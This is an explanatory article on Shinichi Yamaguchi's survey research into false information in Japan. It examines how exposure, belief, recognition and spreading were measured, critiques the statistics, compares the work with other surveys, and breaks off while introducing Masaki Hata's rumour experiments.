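# Shinichi Yamaguchi's surveys of false information in Japan

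## How the surveys measure exposure, belief and spreading

Shinichi Yamaguchi, a Japanese economist who studies online media, has run large surveys since about 2019 on how people in Japan deal with false information. He was born in 1986, earned his doctorate in economics at Keio University, and in 2020 became an associate professor at the Center for Global Communications (GLOCOM), a research centre of the International University of Japan. Most of the surveys discussed here belong to Innovation Nippon, a research series that GLOCOM runs with Google Japan. Yamaguchi has presented their results, for instance in the slides of Yamaguchi (2023), *偽・誤情報の現状とこれから求められる対策* ("The current state of false information and the measures now needed"), to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which leads Japanese policy on online information.

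"False information" here translates 偽・誤情報, a term that covers both disinformation (false on purpose) and misinformation (false by mistake). In the fullest account of the method, *Innovation Nippon 2024 偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究*, Yamaguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2024) give practical reasons for combining the two. A falsehood can do the same public harm whether or not it was deliberate, and neither ordinary readers nor researchers can usually tell which it was. The definition excludes true information spread to cause harm, such as leaked private data.

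Each round of the survey, or wave, has its own respondents and its own set of false claims. The year in a report's title can differ from the year of publication.

| Wave | Published | Fieldwork | Respondents, main survey | False claims | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | – | 5,569 | 12, on COVID-19 vaccines and politics | Tanihara |
| 2022 | 2023 | – | – | False information and conspiracy theories | Tanihara, Oshima |
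| 2024 | April 2024 | 1–5 February 2024 | 5,000 | 15, on politics, health, war and diversity | Watanabe, Tanihara, Oshima and two others |

The rows for 2021 and 2022 are based on Yamaguchi's later presentations, and a dash marks an unresolved detail. The figure of 5,569 is the number of respondents for a table on where people would like to check vaccine information. The surveys go back further than this section's table. GLOCOM's short edition of *Innovation Nippon 2024* (2024) compares its results with a survey from fiscal 2019 and finds that recognition of false claims has hardly changed.

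Some later presentations include 18 claims. Yamaguchi's November 2023 slides for MIC divide them into six each on vaccines, politics and conspiracy theories, and slides published by the education ministry (MEXT, 2023) use the same set. Yamaguchi cites both the 2021 and 2022 reports as the source of these results, so the 18 claims probably combine two waves. In *Relationship between misinformation spreading behaviour and true/false judgments and literacy* (2022), Yamaguchi and his most regular co-author, Tsukasa Tanihara of Ritsumeikan University, studied the spreading of vaccine and political claims, the two subjects of the 2021 wave.

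### From a fact-check to a survey question

The procedure is easiest to follow in the 2024 wave. Yamaguchi and colleagues began by collecting roughly 350 already fact-checked claims from January 2022 to early December 2023, drawing on the Japan Fact-check Center, Litmus, InFact, BuzzFeed, the newspaper Mainichi and others. The fact-checkers had rated many of these "false" and others inaccurate or misleading.

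From this pool the team took three claims in each of five fields: politics favourable to conservatives, politics favourable to liberals, health, war, and diversity (mainly foreigners and LGBTQ people). They preferred recent claims that had spread widely. They left out images and videos because respondents would be reading text, and avoided stories that were too closely tied to a passing event or would require naming a company or product. The chosen claims included one that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government would tax scholarships and unemployment benefits, and another that a Philippine court had issued an international arrest warrant for Bill Gates over vaccine deaths. After the Noto earthquake of 1 January 2024 the team added three claims about the disaster, but the main results on exposure and belief are based on the original 15.

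MyVoice, an internet research company, then ran a screening survey of its registered panel members aged 15 to 69. It collected 33,487 responses, which the team cut to 20,000 after cleaning the data, partly with trap questions that catch people who click without reading. Quotas matched these 20,000 to the national population by sex and five-year age band. The team used the screening to estimate how many people had come across the claims and to find enough of them for a longer questionnaire.

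That second purpose explains the unusual make-up of the main survey. Of its 5,000 respondents, 3,700 had come across at least one of the 15 claims and 1,300 had come across none. People with exposure thus made up 74% of the main sample, twice their 37.0% share in the screening. To correct for this, the team weighted the answers to match the exposure rates that the screening had found in each age and sex band. Ignoring differences between the bands, a person with exposure counts for about 0.5 of a respondent and a person without it for about 2.4. The oversampling gives more detail about people who have come across false claims, but the results for people who have not are based on fewer respondents.

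The team did not warn respondents beforehand that the claims were false, because a warning would have given away the answers. For each claim they recalled seeing or hearing, respondents chose "I think it is correct", "I don't know" or "I think it is wrong". Afterwards the team told all participants, including those who had quit partway, that the claims were untrue.

Yamaguchi and colleagues lastly asked people what they had done after encountering a claim. They counted it as spreading if someone had reposted the claim on social media, sent it through a messaging app, told family, friends or acquaintances in conversation, or passed it on in some other way. They also counted pressing "like" on a social network or video site. They concede that a like differs from the other acts, but include it because X can show liked posts to other users. This broad definition covers both private remarks and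 public posts, and it does not separate people who endorsed a claim from people who repeated it to ask whether it was true.

### What the percentages are percentages of

Three rates recur throughout the surveys. The exposure rate is the share of respondents who say they have come across at least one of the claims. Among people who have come across a claim, the belief rate is the share who judge it true, and the recognition rate is the share who judge it false.

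In February 2024 the exposure rate was 37.0%, or about 7,400 of the 20,000 people in the screening. The published judgements cover only people who had encountered the claim in question. Of these, 51.5% judged it true, 14.5% judged it false and 34.0% did not know.

It is correct that 85.5% "did not recognise the claim as false", but that figure includes the undecided third as well as the believers, so it is easy to misread as the share who believed the claim. Someone who answers "I don't know" about a claim they have never checked has not accepted it, and may be judging sensibly.

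Strictly, 51.5% is a share of encounters with claims, not of people. GLOCOM explains that the charts use averages weighted by how many people had encountered each claim. The calculation adds up the number of people who had encountered and believed each claim, then divides by the total number of encounters. A respondent who had encountered four claims therefore counts four times as much as one who had encountered a single claim.

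Well-known claims also count for more in the average. The most familiar one, that people could now change the sex on their family register without surgery, had reached 15.2% of respondents. It counts about two and a half times as much as the claim that cricket-derived ingredients appear on food labels only as "amino acids", which had reached 6.0%. The family register claim also belongs to the diversity field, where belief was highest, at 58.9%. Belief was lowest for war claims, at 44.5%, so the average would have been different for the same public if the mix of familiar claims had been different.

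People judged the claim true in 51.5% of the encounters they remembered. Yamaguchi and colleagues write that most people believe false information, but the figure does not support that because it is a share of encounters, not of people.

Roughly 9% of all respondents had met the family-register claim and thought it true, if belief in it matched the average for its field (15.2% who had met it times 58.9% belief). The same calculation doesn't work for all 15 claims together, because 37.0% is the share of people who had met at least one claim, while 51.5% is the share of encounters in which the respondent believed the claim. The share of respondents who had met and believed at least one claim could be higher or lower than the product of those figures, 19%, but it cannot exceed 37.0%.

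The panel excludes children under 15 and everyone over 69, so none of these figures is a share of all Japanese people. The belief and recognition rates also cover only people who had encountered a claim, so they don't show how others would have judged it.

The recognition rate also reflects what people thought on the day of the survey, which may differ from their first reaction. In the 2024 survey, respondents who judged a claim false also reported what they had thought of it earlier. For the war claims, only 46.9% of these respondents had considered the claim false all along. The rest had once been unsure or had believed it.

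### Limits of the design

An online panel consists of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. Quotas can give it the right numbers of men and women in each age band, but they cannot make its members typical in politics, education or time spent online. Panel members probably encounter more online rumours than people who rarely use the internet, though this can't be tested with the survey data. The age limit may also matter. Exposure in 2024 was higher among people in their teens, twenties, fifties and sixties than among those in their thirties and forties, so people in their seventies may not resemble the average.

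The measured exposure rate also depends on memory. Some of the claims had been circulating for many months before February 2024, and respondents will have forgotten some of what they saw. Others may have falsely remembered a claim because it resembled a headline about the same subject. Surveys often check for false memories by including an invented claim and counting how many people recall it, but the 15 items behind the exposure rate had all really circulated. These errors push the rate in opposite directions, and there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

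Respondents can also simply give a wrong answer. Alongside the 2024 survey, the team interviewed five people chosen through a separate screening because they reported having shared false information and using fact-checking sites. After the interview began, one of them said that the screening answer had been a mistake and that they did not know what fact-checking was and had never used such a site. One case is little evidence about 20,000 respondents, but it shows that a wrong answer can pass through screening unnoticed.

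The choice of claims may be the largest limitation. The team sampled falsehoods that had spread widely and that fact-checkers had thought worth checking, so the results cannot represent all the false information circulating in Japan. The team also excluded images and videos, which make up much of what people see on social media. It took three claims per field to keep the fields balanced, since health alone supplied 89 of the items in the original pool.

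The number of claims also matters, because a longer list gives each respondent more chances to have encountered at least one. The exposure rate was 40.4% with 12 claims in the 2021 wave and 37.0% with 15 claims in 2024, but the difference is not evidence that false information became rarer. Recognition is just as sensitive to subject matter. In the 2021 wave, it averaged 43.4% for vaccine claims and 20.3% for political ones, a gap Yamaguchi attributes to the mass media's efforts to publicise accurate information about vaccines.

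Fact-checkers had faulted all 15 claims in the 2024 set, and Yamaguchi's accounts of the 2021 and 2022 waves likewise report only judgements of false claims and conspiracy theories. Without true claims for comparison, the rates cannot show how much of a result reflects skill at telling true claims from false ones and how much reflects a general readiness to believe. A respondent who called every claim false would score 100% for recognition and one who accepted every claim would score zero, though neither would have shown any ability to distinguish true claims from false ones.

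Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates accuracy from bias using two numbers: the share of false claims that people call false (H) and the share of true claims that they wrongly call false (F). Its measure of skill is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the 2024 wave, H is 14.5%, but this published recognition rate is equally consistent with no skill and with real skill. If the same people would also have called 14.5% of true claims false, d′ is zero and they were in effect guessing. If they would have called only 2% of true claims false, d′ is about 1.0, which means they had real skill but were very reluctant to call anything false.

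The same ambiguity affects comparisons between groups. If older respondents recognise fewer political falsehoods than younger ones, they may be worse at judging political claims or more inclined to trust what they read, whether true or false. A course that taught people to distrust everything would also raise the recognition rate.

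## How many people meet false claims and fail to recognise them

In Yamaguchi's surveys, between 13% and about 22% of people recognised political and mixed claims as false. For COVID-19 vaccine claims and conspiracy theories, the share was above 40%. The rates in the table are percentages of people who had encountered the claim, though the base for 2020 is uncertain.

| Wave | Subject | False claims | Exposure rate | Recognition rate |
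|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Eight genres | 9 | – | 22.5% |
| 2021 | COVID-19 vaccines | 6 | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| 2021 | Politics | 6 | 26.4% | 20.3% or 13.0% |
| 2022 | Conspiracy theories | 6 | 19.1% | 41.7% |
| 2024 | Politics, health, war, diversity | 15 | 37.0% | 14.5% |

### The "80% deceived" headline

In his 2020 survey, Yamaguchi questioned about 6,000 people on nine false stories, chosen from eight genres for balance. On average, 77.5% failed to realise that a story was false. The figure ranged from 65.3% for the story most often recognised as false to 85.6% for the one least often recognised. FRIDAY DIGITAL rounded the average up in the headline of a January 2023 article, *About 80% of Japanese are Unknowingly Deceived by Internet's Fake News*.

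FRIDAY DIGITAL names none of the nine stories. The article opens with two examples of false claims that circulated in 2022, that Ukrainians committed the Bucha massacre and that vaccinated people will die within five years. The massacre happened two years after the survey, so at least the first claim cannot have been among the nine.

It is also unclear which group the 77.5% is a percentage of. The article refers to "respondents", which taken literally means all 6,000, but in the later waves Yamaguchi counts only people who had already met the claim. The English wording is too loose to settle the question. For example, the article also states that people in their fifties and sixties "accounted for more than 80% of the respondents", which only makes sense if it means that more than 80% of that age group failed to spot the falsehoods.

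The headline is wrong whichever group the figure covers. If it covers only people who had come across a story, it leaves out everyone who had not. If it covers all 6,000 respondents, it includes people who first saw the story in the questionnaire and so had not been deceived by the internet.

Failing to recognise a falsehood also differs from believing it. In 2024, respondents failed to call the claim false in 85.5% of cases and judged it true in 51.5%, or about 60% of those failures. Applying the same proportion to the 2020 figure of 77.5% gives about 47%, assuming that respondents could also answer "I don't know" that year. This estimate is rough because the stories were different, but it is well below 80%.

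Like the press, Yamaguchi has blurred the difference between believing false information and failing to recognise it as false. In November 2023 he showed a seminar for teachers a slide of recognition rates under a heading that many people believe false information. The equivalent slide for MIC that month had a more accurate heading, that many people cannot tell that false information is false.

### Vaccines and politics

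In the 2021 wave, 37.1% of respondents had met at least one of six false claims about vaccines, and 26.4% had met at least one of six false political claims, according to Yamaguchi (2023), *Withフェイク2.0時代における偽・誤情報問題の未来と求められる対策* ("The future of false information in the age of 'with fake 2.0' and the measures needed").

The slides don't give the wording of these twelve claims, but they describe two false political stories that Yamaguchi used in an experiment for a 2022 book. One was that former prime minister Shinzo Abe had told parliament that raising taxes on the rich was a ridiculous policy, and the other was that the opposition politician Renho had opposed a 2004 revision of the child abuse prevention law. Yamaguchi compared people's support for each politician before and after they learned of the story, with 4,297 answers on Abe and 4,615 on Renho. Many lowered their support, and weak supporters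 were the most likely to do so. The comparison cannot show how long the change lasted, or whether people would have reacted as strongly to an equally unflattering true story.

### Two recognition rates for political claims

Yamaguchi gave MIC two different recognition rates for political claims in 2023. *2030年に豊かな情報社会を築くために* ("Building a rich information society by 2030"; Yamaguchi, 2023), from February, gives 20.3%, as do Yamaguchi's March slides. In November, Yamaguchi put the rate at 13%. The teachers' slides from the same month give the full breakdown: 53.9% judged the political claims true, 33.1% were unsure and 13.0% judged them false. Each figure appears in two presentations, so a typing error is unlikely. None of the four presentations explains the change.

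The most likely reason is that the figures come from different waves. In February and March, Yamaguchi cited only the 2021 report for these results, but in November he cited both the 2021 and 2022 reports. The November charts include teenagers, whereas a table from the 2021 wave starts with people in their twenties. Yamaguchi also cites the 2022 wave for a chart of how people passed on ordinary false claims and conspiracy theories, so that wave covered both.

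The exposure figures also raise the suspicion that the data come from two samples. In March Yamaguchi reported that 40.4% of respondents had met at least one of the twelve claims. If the 37.1% and 26.4% describe the same respondents, then 23.1% had met claims of both kinds (37.1 + 26.4 − 40.4). That would be seven in eight of the people who had met a political claim, which is a large overlap even though heavy internet users may well meet both kinds.

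The vaccine rate is hard to reconcile with this explanation because it was 43.4% in all four presentations, and a new sample would rarely reproduce a rate to the decimal. Perhaps Yamaguchi replaced only the political results. Switching from a simple average of the six claims to one weighted by encounters could also have changed the political rate, though it would normally have changed the vaccine rate too. Adding teenagers cannot be the cause, since their rate (14.6%) was above the average of 13.0%.

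Either an eighth or a fifth of people who had met a false political claim recognised it as false. The gap in recognition between vaccine claims and political claims is large either way, at 23 or 30 percentage points.

### Did the mass media make the difference?

Yamaguchi's explanation, in both the February and March slides, was that the mass media had actively put out correct information about vaccines. This is a reasonable guess, because in the 2021 survey 42.3% chose television, newspapers and other mass media as a convenient place to check vaccine information, ahead of government websites at 32.6%.

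Twitter also provides some evidence. On 16 March 2021, when the media reported that Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga had been vaccinated, 95% of tweets about a rumour that the injection was fake supported the rumour. Yamaguchi reports that after a fact-check came out, 99.79% of tweets were spreading its result. But this count covers only people who were tweeting, and those who had believed the rumour may have stopped tweeting about it.

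The three health claims in the 2024 wave included one about vaccines, the invented arrest warrant for Bill Gates, but they circulated after the most intense period of vaccine coverage. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that teenagers and people in their sixties recognised false health claims most often, at rates of only 16.8% and 17.1%. Health falsehoods are therefore not easy to recognise in general, and something about the earlier vaccine claims made them easier.

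People may have recognised false vaccine claims more often than false political claims because the vaccine claims were less plausible, rather than because of news coverage. They recognised conspiracy theories almost as often as vaccine claims (41.7% against 43.4%), though the media are unlikely to have corrected all six conspiracy theories as thoroughly as they had covered vaccines. If the vaccine list contained several wild claims and the political list contained mostly believable ones, the gap would have appeared even without news coverage.

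Few people say the media helped them recognise a false claim. In 2024 Yamaguchi and colleagues asked those who judged a claim false how they had noticed. The most common answer was that it seemed odd on reflection (27.3%), followed by no particular reason (24.9%) and an unclear source (21.7%). Only 8.6% said they had seen television or newspapers report that it was false. For claims about war the share was 16.5%, at least double that in any other field. People may forget where they picked up a correction, so these answers probably understate how much the media helped. The survey also took place in 2024, when no public information effort matched the scale of the vaccination campaign.

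One way to test this would be to count how many television and newspaper items had corrected each claim before the fieldwork. If Yamaguchi is right, people should be more likely to recognise a claim as false the more often it had been corrected. Journalists may prefer to correct absurd claims, which are easier to reject anyway, so people who had never seen the claims would also need to rate how plausible they are. The result would be shaky with only twelve claims, so a longer list would help.

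The survey data include people's media use, so they could support a second test. If corrections were the reason people recognised false vaccine claims, regular viewers of television news should outperform non-viewers by more on vaccine claims than on political claims. An overall difference between the two groups would not be enough evidence of this, since people who follow the news may be better informed about everything. The fact-check experiment in the 2024 report shows that reading a correction can change people's judgement, but it does not show that corrections had this effect on vaccine claims.

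Corrections may also affect the exposure rate. Someone who first came across a vaccine rumour in a news item debunking it would count as exposed, and would probably recognise it as false. Heavy coverage of corrections could therefore raise both exposure and recognition without changing the mind of anyone who believed the rumour. To rule this out, a survey would have to ask where people first came across each claim.

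### Conspiracy theories

Yamaguchi defines a conspiracy theory as the idea that a powerful group or organisation is behind some event. Examples in the slides include claims that vaccines are meant to reduce the population, that a sniper on a rooftop shot Abe, and that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election. These may not be the six items used in the survey.

In the 2022 wave, 19.1% of respondents had come across at least one of the six theories. The sample was apparently 13,000 people, so about 2,500 of them had. Among people who had come across a theory, 41.7% judged it false, so at most 58.3% believed it.

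At most 19.1% of respondents had met one of the six conspiracy theories and believed it, and the real figure must be well below that, because many rejected the theories or were unsure. The survey doesn't show what share of Japanese people believe in conspiracy theories overall, since it misses anyone who believes a theory that was not on the list or who would have accepted one of the six on first hearing it.

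Election surveys at Waseda University found much less belief in conspiracy theories in 2021 and 2022 than in 2019, according to *Support for Conspiracy Theories among Japanese Citizens as seen in Public Opinion Surveys*. Many citizens came to reject the theories strongly during the pandemic, though a significant minority still believed them. This fits the high recognition rate in Yamaguchi's 2022 wave and is some evidence against the idea that nothing has improved since 2019.

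### The 2024 claims by subject

In 2024 claims about diversity had reached the most people. 18.5% had met at least one of the three, compared with 18.1% for political claims that favoured liberals and 12.7% for claims about war. The best-known single claim was the story about changing one's registered sex without surgery, followed by the claims that Kishida's government would tax scholarships and unemployment benefits (10.8%) and that the government planned to require the My Number national identity card for using YouTube or X (8.5%).

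Claims that favoured conservatives had reached fewer people. One was that 9 trillion yen from the gender equality budget was going to left-wing activists, and another was that Japan had been diplomatically isolated from the whole world under the Democratic Party government. This difference in reach doesn't show that liberals in Japan spread more falsehoods, because there were only three claims for each side, and the two most familiar liberal ones concerned supposed government plans that would have affected many people.

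Yamaguchi and colleagues also asked people who believed a claim how it had made them feel. Overall, 31.0% reported anger and 25.2% anxiety, while 26.5% felt nothing in particular. Anger was most common for claims that favoured conservatives, with more than half of believers reporting it. Health and war claims tended to cause anxiety. The diversity claims, which people believed most often, left 37.3% of believers with no particular feeling. This suggests that people can believe a claim without being provoked by it, although they may not remember it unless it provokes them.

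Of the people who judged a health claim false, only 5.9% said they had earlier thought it true. Yamaguchi and colleagues accept that this could mean either that people recognise false health claims at once or that they hardly ever correct themselves after believing one.

### Has recognition improved since 2019?

In the short edition of the 2024 report, Yamaguchi and colleagues write that fewer than 20% of people in every age group notice that the claims are false, and that this has hardly changed since the fiscal 2019 survey. They cite this to argue that Japan needs stronger measures.

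The published recognition rates rose and then fell. Fiscal 2019 ended in March 2020, so the survey in question is probably the one with nine stories, in which 22.5% recognised the falsehood on average. Recognition then reached 43.4% for vaccine claims and 41.7% for conspiracy theories, before falling to 14.5% in 2024. The apparent trend depends on which figures are compared, since the rate for vaccine claims is almost double the first figure, while the 2024 rate is about a third below it.

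Recognition rates from different waves are not directly comparable, because each wave used different claims. Within the 2020 survey, recognition ranged from 14.4% for the hardest story to 34.7% for the easiest, so the choice of claims could easily account for a change of eight points between two surveys.

The political results are the closest to a like-for-like series, but the discrepancy over the 2021 rate makes them hard to compare over time. If the rate was 13.0%, recognition of political claims looks similar to the overall rate in 2024. If it was 20.3%, recognition appears to have dropped. Either way, most people who had met a political falsehood did not identify it as false.

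Repeating some claims in every wave would only partly help, because older claims have had longer to attract corrections. Drawing a larger random sample of recent fact-checked claims each time would work better. The surveys would also need true stories for comparison. The 2022 wave included factual news, at least in its question about how people passed stories on. If it also asked whether people thought that news was true, the answers could provide a starting point.

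### Comparison with other surveys

In its own surveys, MIC asks people whether they have seen fake news, rather than showing them false claims. Its 2021 white paper reports the kinds that 1,341 people said they had seen. The most common were sport, entertainment and culture (43.0%), society and crime (38.3%), health and daily life (26.0%) and disasters (25.3%). Domestic politics was near the bottom, at 16.8%.

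These answers can include only stories that people took to be false, so someone who believes a political falsehood will not report it. The low figure for politics is therefore consistent with Yamaguchi's finding that people rarely recognise political falsehoods, and it does not show that there are few of them. People may also count accurate reports that they distrust. Showing people real examples of false claims is a better way to measure how far they have spread, although it depends on memory and on which examples are chosen.

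In another MIC survey, *国内外における偽情報に関する意識調査* ("Attitudes to disinformation in Japan and abroad"), Mizuho Research & Technologies (2022) asked people how confident they were that they could tell true information from false. Their confidence may differ from their ability to recognise false claims.

The MIC series has the advantage of repeating questions. Nomura Research Institute's 2021 *「フェイクニュース」に関するアンケート* ("Questionnaire on 'fake news'") compared answers from February 2020 and March 2021 on how often people met fake news and how well they dealt with it. Mizuho's 2023 survey also repeated some questions from February 2022. It covered 2,000 people in Japan and 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France and South Korea. All of them used online services at least once a week, so its exposure figures should be higher than those for the general public. Mizuho's 2024 survey includes a test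 in which people judge whether news headlines are true, which is closer to Yamaguchi's method than a question about confidence.

MIC published a further survey in May 2025, in which one in four people who had encountered false information said they had passed it on in some way, according to the security company Trend Micro. Yamaguchi also supervised the 2025 and 2026 Information Integrity Surveys by Dentsu Soken, a research and consulting company in the Dentsu group. These two surveys would extend the series of recognition rates only if they used comparable claims and counted only people who had encountered them.

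A speaker in Dentsu-ho, a Dentsu trade publication, says middle-aged and older voters are turning to video sites for political information, having once used them mainly for entertainment. Respondents in the 2024 wave saw only written claims, so the survey may miss a growing part of what people encounter.

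## Who is misled and who passes false claims on

Yamaguchi's findings on whether older people are easier to mislead vary from survey to survey. People in their fifties and sixties did worse than average in the survey with nine false stories. In September 2020, Yamaguchi ran a different survey, which asked 5,991 people about 20 false claims, half about COVID-19 and half about domestic politics. Yamaguchi reported in April 2021 slides for MIC that age made no difference to how often people recognised the political claims as false. In the 2021 wave, people in their fifties and sixties recognised fewer false claims than younger people, especially on politics. In 2024, there was little difference between age groups.

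The choice of political claims could explain this back-and-forth. In 2024 Yamaguchi and colleagues found that people in their fifties and sixties were more likely to believe claims that favoured conservatives than claims that favoured liberals. Teenagers showed the same pattern, recognising as false 17.8% of the claims favouring liberals but 9.2% of those favouring conservatives. A list made up mostly of claims that favour conservatives would therefore make the oldest and youngest respondents look gullible. The teenage figures are rough, since only 357 teenagers took the main survey and fewer still had come across any given claim.

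### Trust, interest and checking habits

The 2024 team also ran a regression on 8,405 judgements by people who had come across a claim, to see how each trait relates to recognising the claim as false when the other traits are held constant. Women were 1.4 percentage points less likely than men to recognise a claim as false. Each step up a seven-point scale of interest in news added 0.8 percentage points to the likelihood of recognition. Age, a university degree and political leaning had no clear relation to recognition.

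Trust in a medium mattered more than time spent on it. People who trusted social media were 2.6 points less likely to recognise a false claim, and people who trusted online news were 2.8 points less likely, but the hours they spent on either made no measurable difference. People who trusted radio, magazines and other mass media outside television and newspapers were 2.9 points more likely to recognise one. The September 2020 results were similar. Yamaguchi found that trusting social media or email made people easier to fool, but getting news from social media did not in itself do so. People dissatisfied with the mass media or their own lives also recognised fewer falsehoods, especially political ones.

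Of the checking habits in the 2024 survey, opening a link to verify the source had the strongest relation to recognising false information. People who did so scored 4.9 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 14.5%. Recognition was 2.7 points higher among people who searched for images and 2.8 points lower among those who read others' comments to check a story. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the comments may persuade readers, or that readers see mostly comments from people who already agree. The most common habits, checking who had issued the information (43.7% of people) and searching for keywords (39.3%), showed no benefit. Only 9.3% opened links and 6.7% searched for images.

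These results are a weak basis for advice. Different habits helped in the September 2020 survey. For political claims, it helped to check who had issued the information and think about its purpose. For COVID-19 claims, it helped to find the primary source and consider the writer's tone. Opening links made no difference that year, and no habit that appeared in both surveys helped in both. Respondents also described their usual habits rather than what they did with these claims. The team had chosen claims that worked as plain text, so image searches probably appeared useful because people who do them are more careful in general.

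The significance tests also make the results look more certain than they are. The 8,405 judgements came from at most 3,700 people, but the standard errors account only for similarity among answers about the same claim, not among answers from the same person. The method also tends to understate uncertainty when there are only 15 claims. The model contains 44 traits and habits, so about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the results for sex (p = 0.041) and image searches (p = 0.043) could easily be those two. The link result is much firmer (p < 0.001). The model as a whole predicts recognition poorly. Its pseudo R² is 0.035, on a scale that starts at 0 when the variables add nothing and approaches 1 when they predict perfectly.

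### A model of spreading

Yamaguchi and Tanihara tested two hypotheses with the 2021 data on vaccines and politics. One was that people who believe a false claim are likelier to spread it than people who do not. The other was that people with lower media and information literacy are likelier to spread false claims than people with higher literacy. They used a logit model, which in simplified form is:

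log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁·Judgement + β₂·Literacy + β₃·Media + β₄·Person + γ·Claim

Here p is the probability that a particular person spread a particular claim, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The constant α is the log odds when every variable is zero, and each β is the change in the log odds when its variable rises by one unit.

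- Judgement records whether the person thinks the claim is true or false. In the 2024 version, people who are undecided serve as the baseline.
- Literacy holds the person's media and information literacy scores.
- Media covers the person's media use.
- Person covers background factors. In 2024 these were interest in news, political leaning and extremity, years online, sex, age and education.
- Claim gives each false claim its own constant, so that a claim everybody repeats does not distort the comparison between people.

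Yamaguchi reports changes in probability because changes in log odds are hard to picture. For a small change in a variable, the probability changes by about β × p(1 − p). The same β therefore changes the probability nearly three times as much for someone with a 50% chance of spreading a claim as for someone with a 10% chance. In 2024 the team calculated this change for every observation and took the average.

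The data supported both hypotheses, for claims spread on social media and in conversation. For vaccine claims, Yamaguchi reports that people who believed a claim were 20.7 percentage points more likely to spread it than people who recognised it as false. The likelihood of spreading a claim differed by 27.1 points between people with the lowest and highest possible media literacy scores. The tendencies were the same for political claims.

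In 2024 the effect of belief was much smaller. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, compared with undecided people, believers were 10.3 points more likely to spread a false claim and people who recognised it as false were 5.0 points more likely. The 5.3-point gap between the two groups was about a quarter of the 2021 figure for vaccines, though the claims differed and the definition of spreading may have too. Some people who recognised a claim as false were presumably sharing it as a warning. People who visited fact-checking sites were 5.4 points more likely to recognise a false claim and 12.3 points more likely to spread one, which makes sense if many of them were telling others it was false.

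The media literacy result held up better. In 2024, spreading differed by 25.2 percentage points between the lowest literacy score (1) and the highest (4). But those scores are extremes; the average was 2.82, and every age group averaged between 2.76 and 2.84. A more ordinary difference of half a point in score corresponds to about four percentage points of spreading.

None of these estimates shows cause and effect. People in each wave were surveyed once, after they had met the claim and decided whether to pass it on. Someone who repeated a rumour to friends may have grown attached to it and so still believed it when surveyed. Someone else may have shared it in good faith, then received a correction, and now count as a person who recognised it as false. A third factor could also affect both belief and sharing. For example, people who dislike a politician may be quick to believe and repeat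 a damaging story. The model can control only for what the survey measured. To test whether belief causes spreading, researchers could show a correction to a random half of the respondents and see whether that half passes on the claim less often. The fact-check experiment in the 2024 survey also used random assignment, but it measured only what people believed afterwards.

### Does literacy protect people?

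The literacy results appear to contradict each other. In a 2022 book, probably drawing on the September 2020 survey, Yamaguchi reported that people with higher media literacy spread more false information. In the 2021 data, they spread less. In 2024, people with higher literacy spread less false information but were no better at recognizing it, even though information literacy had clearly helped recognition in September 2020. The table shows these results alongside how respondents earned a high literacy score.

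| Survey | Measure | Basis of the score | Recognition | Spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Information literacy | Test | More | – |
| 2020 (probably) | Media literacy | Self-report | – | More |
| 2021 | Information literacy | Test | – | Less |
| 2021 | Media literacy | – | – | Less |
| 2024 | Information literacy | Test | No clear relation | Less |
| 2024 | Media literacy | Views on how media work | No clear relation | Less |
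| 2024 | Critical thinking | Test | No clear relation | Less |
| 2024 | Critical thinking | Self-rating | Less | More |

The information literacy test measures something close to reading comprehension. In 2024 respondents had to pick out the raw data from a list, find the sentence about a restaurant that contained no opinion, and say what followed for certain from a short news item about the Amazon rainforest. The average score was 3.51 out of 5. The waves from 2020 to 2022 used a similar test.

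The 2022 and 2024 waves measured media literacy by how far people agreed with nine statements. People scored higher if they disagreed that online news is neutral and objective, or if they agreed that sponsors sometimes influence content. They did not rate their own ability, but the score is not quite a test of skill either, because someone who distrusts all media would do well.

In 2024 the same people rated their own critical thinking and took a test of it, which allows the clearest comparison between self-rated and measured ability. They rated themselves on 27 items, such as understanding other people and not believing things too readily, and then solved 20 inference problems. People who rated themselves higher were more likely to spread false information, by 1.3 percentage points for each step on a seven-point scale, while those who scored higher on the test were less likely to, by 0.4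 points for each correct answer. Over the full range of each scale, the difference is about eight points.

The difference between self-rated and tested skill therefore explains fairly well why the findings on spreading conflict. On every self-rated measure, people with high scores spread more false claims, and none of the other measures shows this. Yamaguchi and colleagues also connect the 2024 self-rating with the self-reported media literacy in the 2022 book. However, the two concern different abilities, which weakens the explanation. A survey that both tested people's media literacy and asked them to rate it themselves would settle the matter.

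The way information literacy was measured does not explain the conflicting findings on recognition, since the scores came from a test in both 2020 and 2024. The statistical method may partly explain them. In 2020 Yamaguchi chose the variables by stepwise selection, which keeps those that fit the data well, drops the rest, and tends to exaggerate the effects of those it keeps. The claims also covered different subjects. Information literacy helped most with COVID-19 claims in 2020, many of which were doubtful on their face. Careful reading helps less with a plausible claim about what a politician said, because the reader needs to know the facts.

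People who rated their own critical thinking more highly also did worse at recognition, scoring 1.1 points lower for each step up in self-rating. A member of the project's expert panel suggested that the habit of doubting information can lead people towards conspiracy theories. Another possible explanation is that some people agree with any statement in a questionnaire. They would rate themselves highly on all 27 items and also tend to call a claim correct.

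Careless answering could produce more of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random does badly on tests and, because most people do not spread the claims they meet, probably reports more spreading than average. Careless answers can also lower scores on the media literacy scale, where strongly agreeing with all nine statements gives 2.33 and strongly disagreeing with all of them gives 2.67, both below the average. Random clicking might hide a real benefit of literacy for recognising false claims, because someone choosing at random among three options calls a third of the claims false, far above the 14.5% of 2024. In September 2020, 58.9% recognised the COVID-19 claims as false, so random clicking would have lowered the rate and made literacy look more useful. Running the model again without the fastest respondents would show how much of the problem remains after the trap questions.

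### Political knowledge

Independent work by Masaki Hata, a political scientist at Kyoto Prefectural University, gives another reason to doubt that informed people are safe from being misled. His paper *Impact of political rumor spread on political consequences* (2022) reports two survey experiments. Hata suspected that people hide their belief in rumours from interviewers, so in 2019 he gave about 1,500 people a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they accept, but not which ones. Some receive a list with the rumour added, and the difference in the average count gives the share who believe it.

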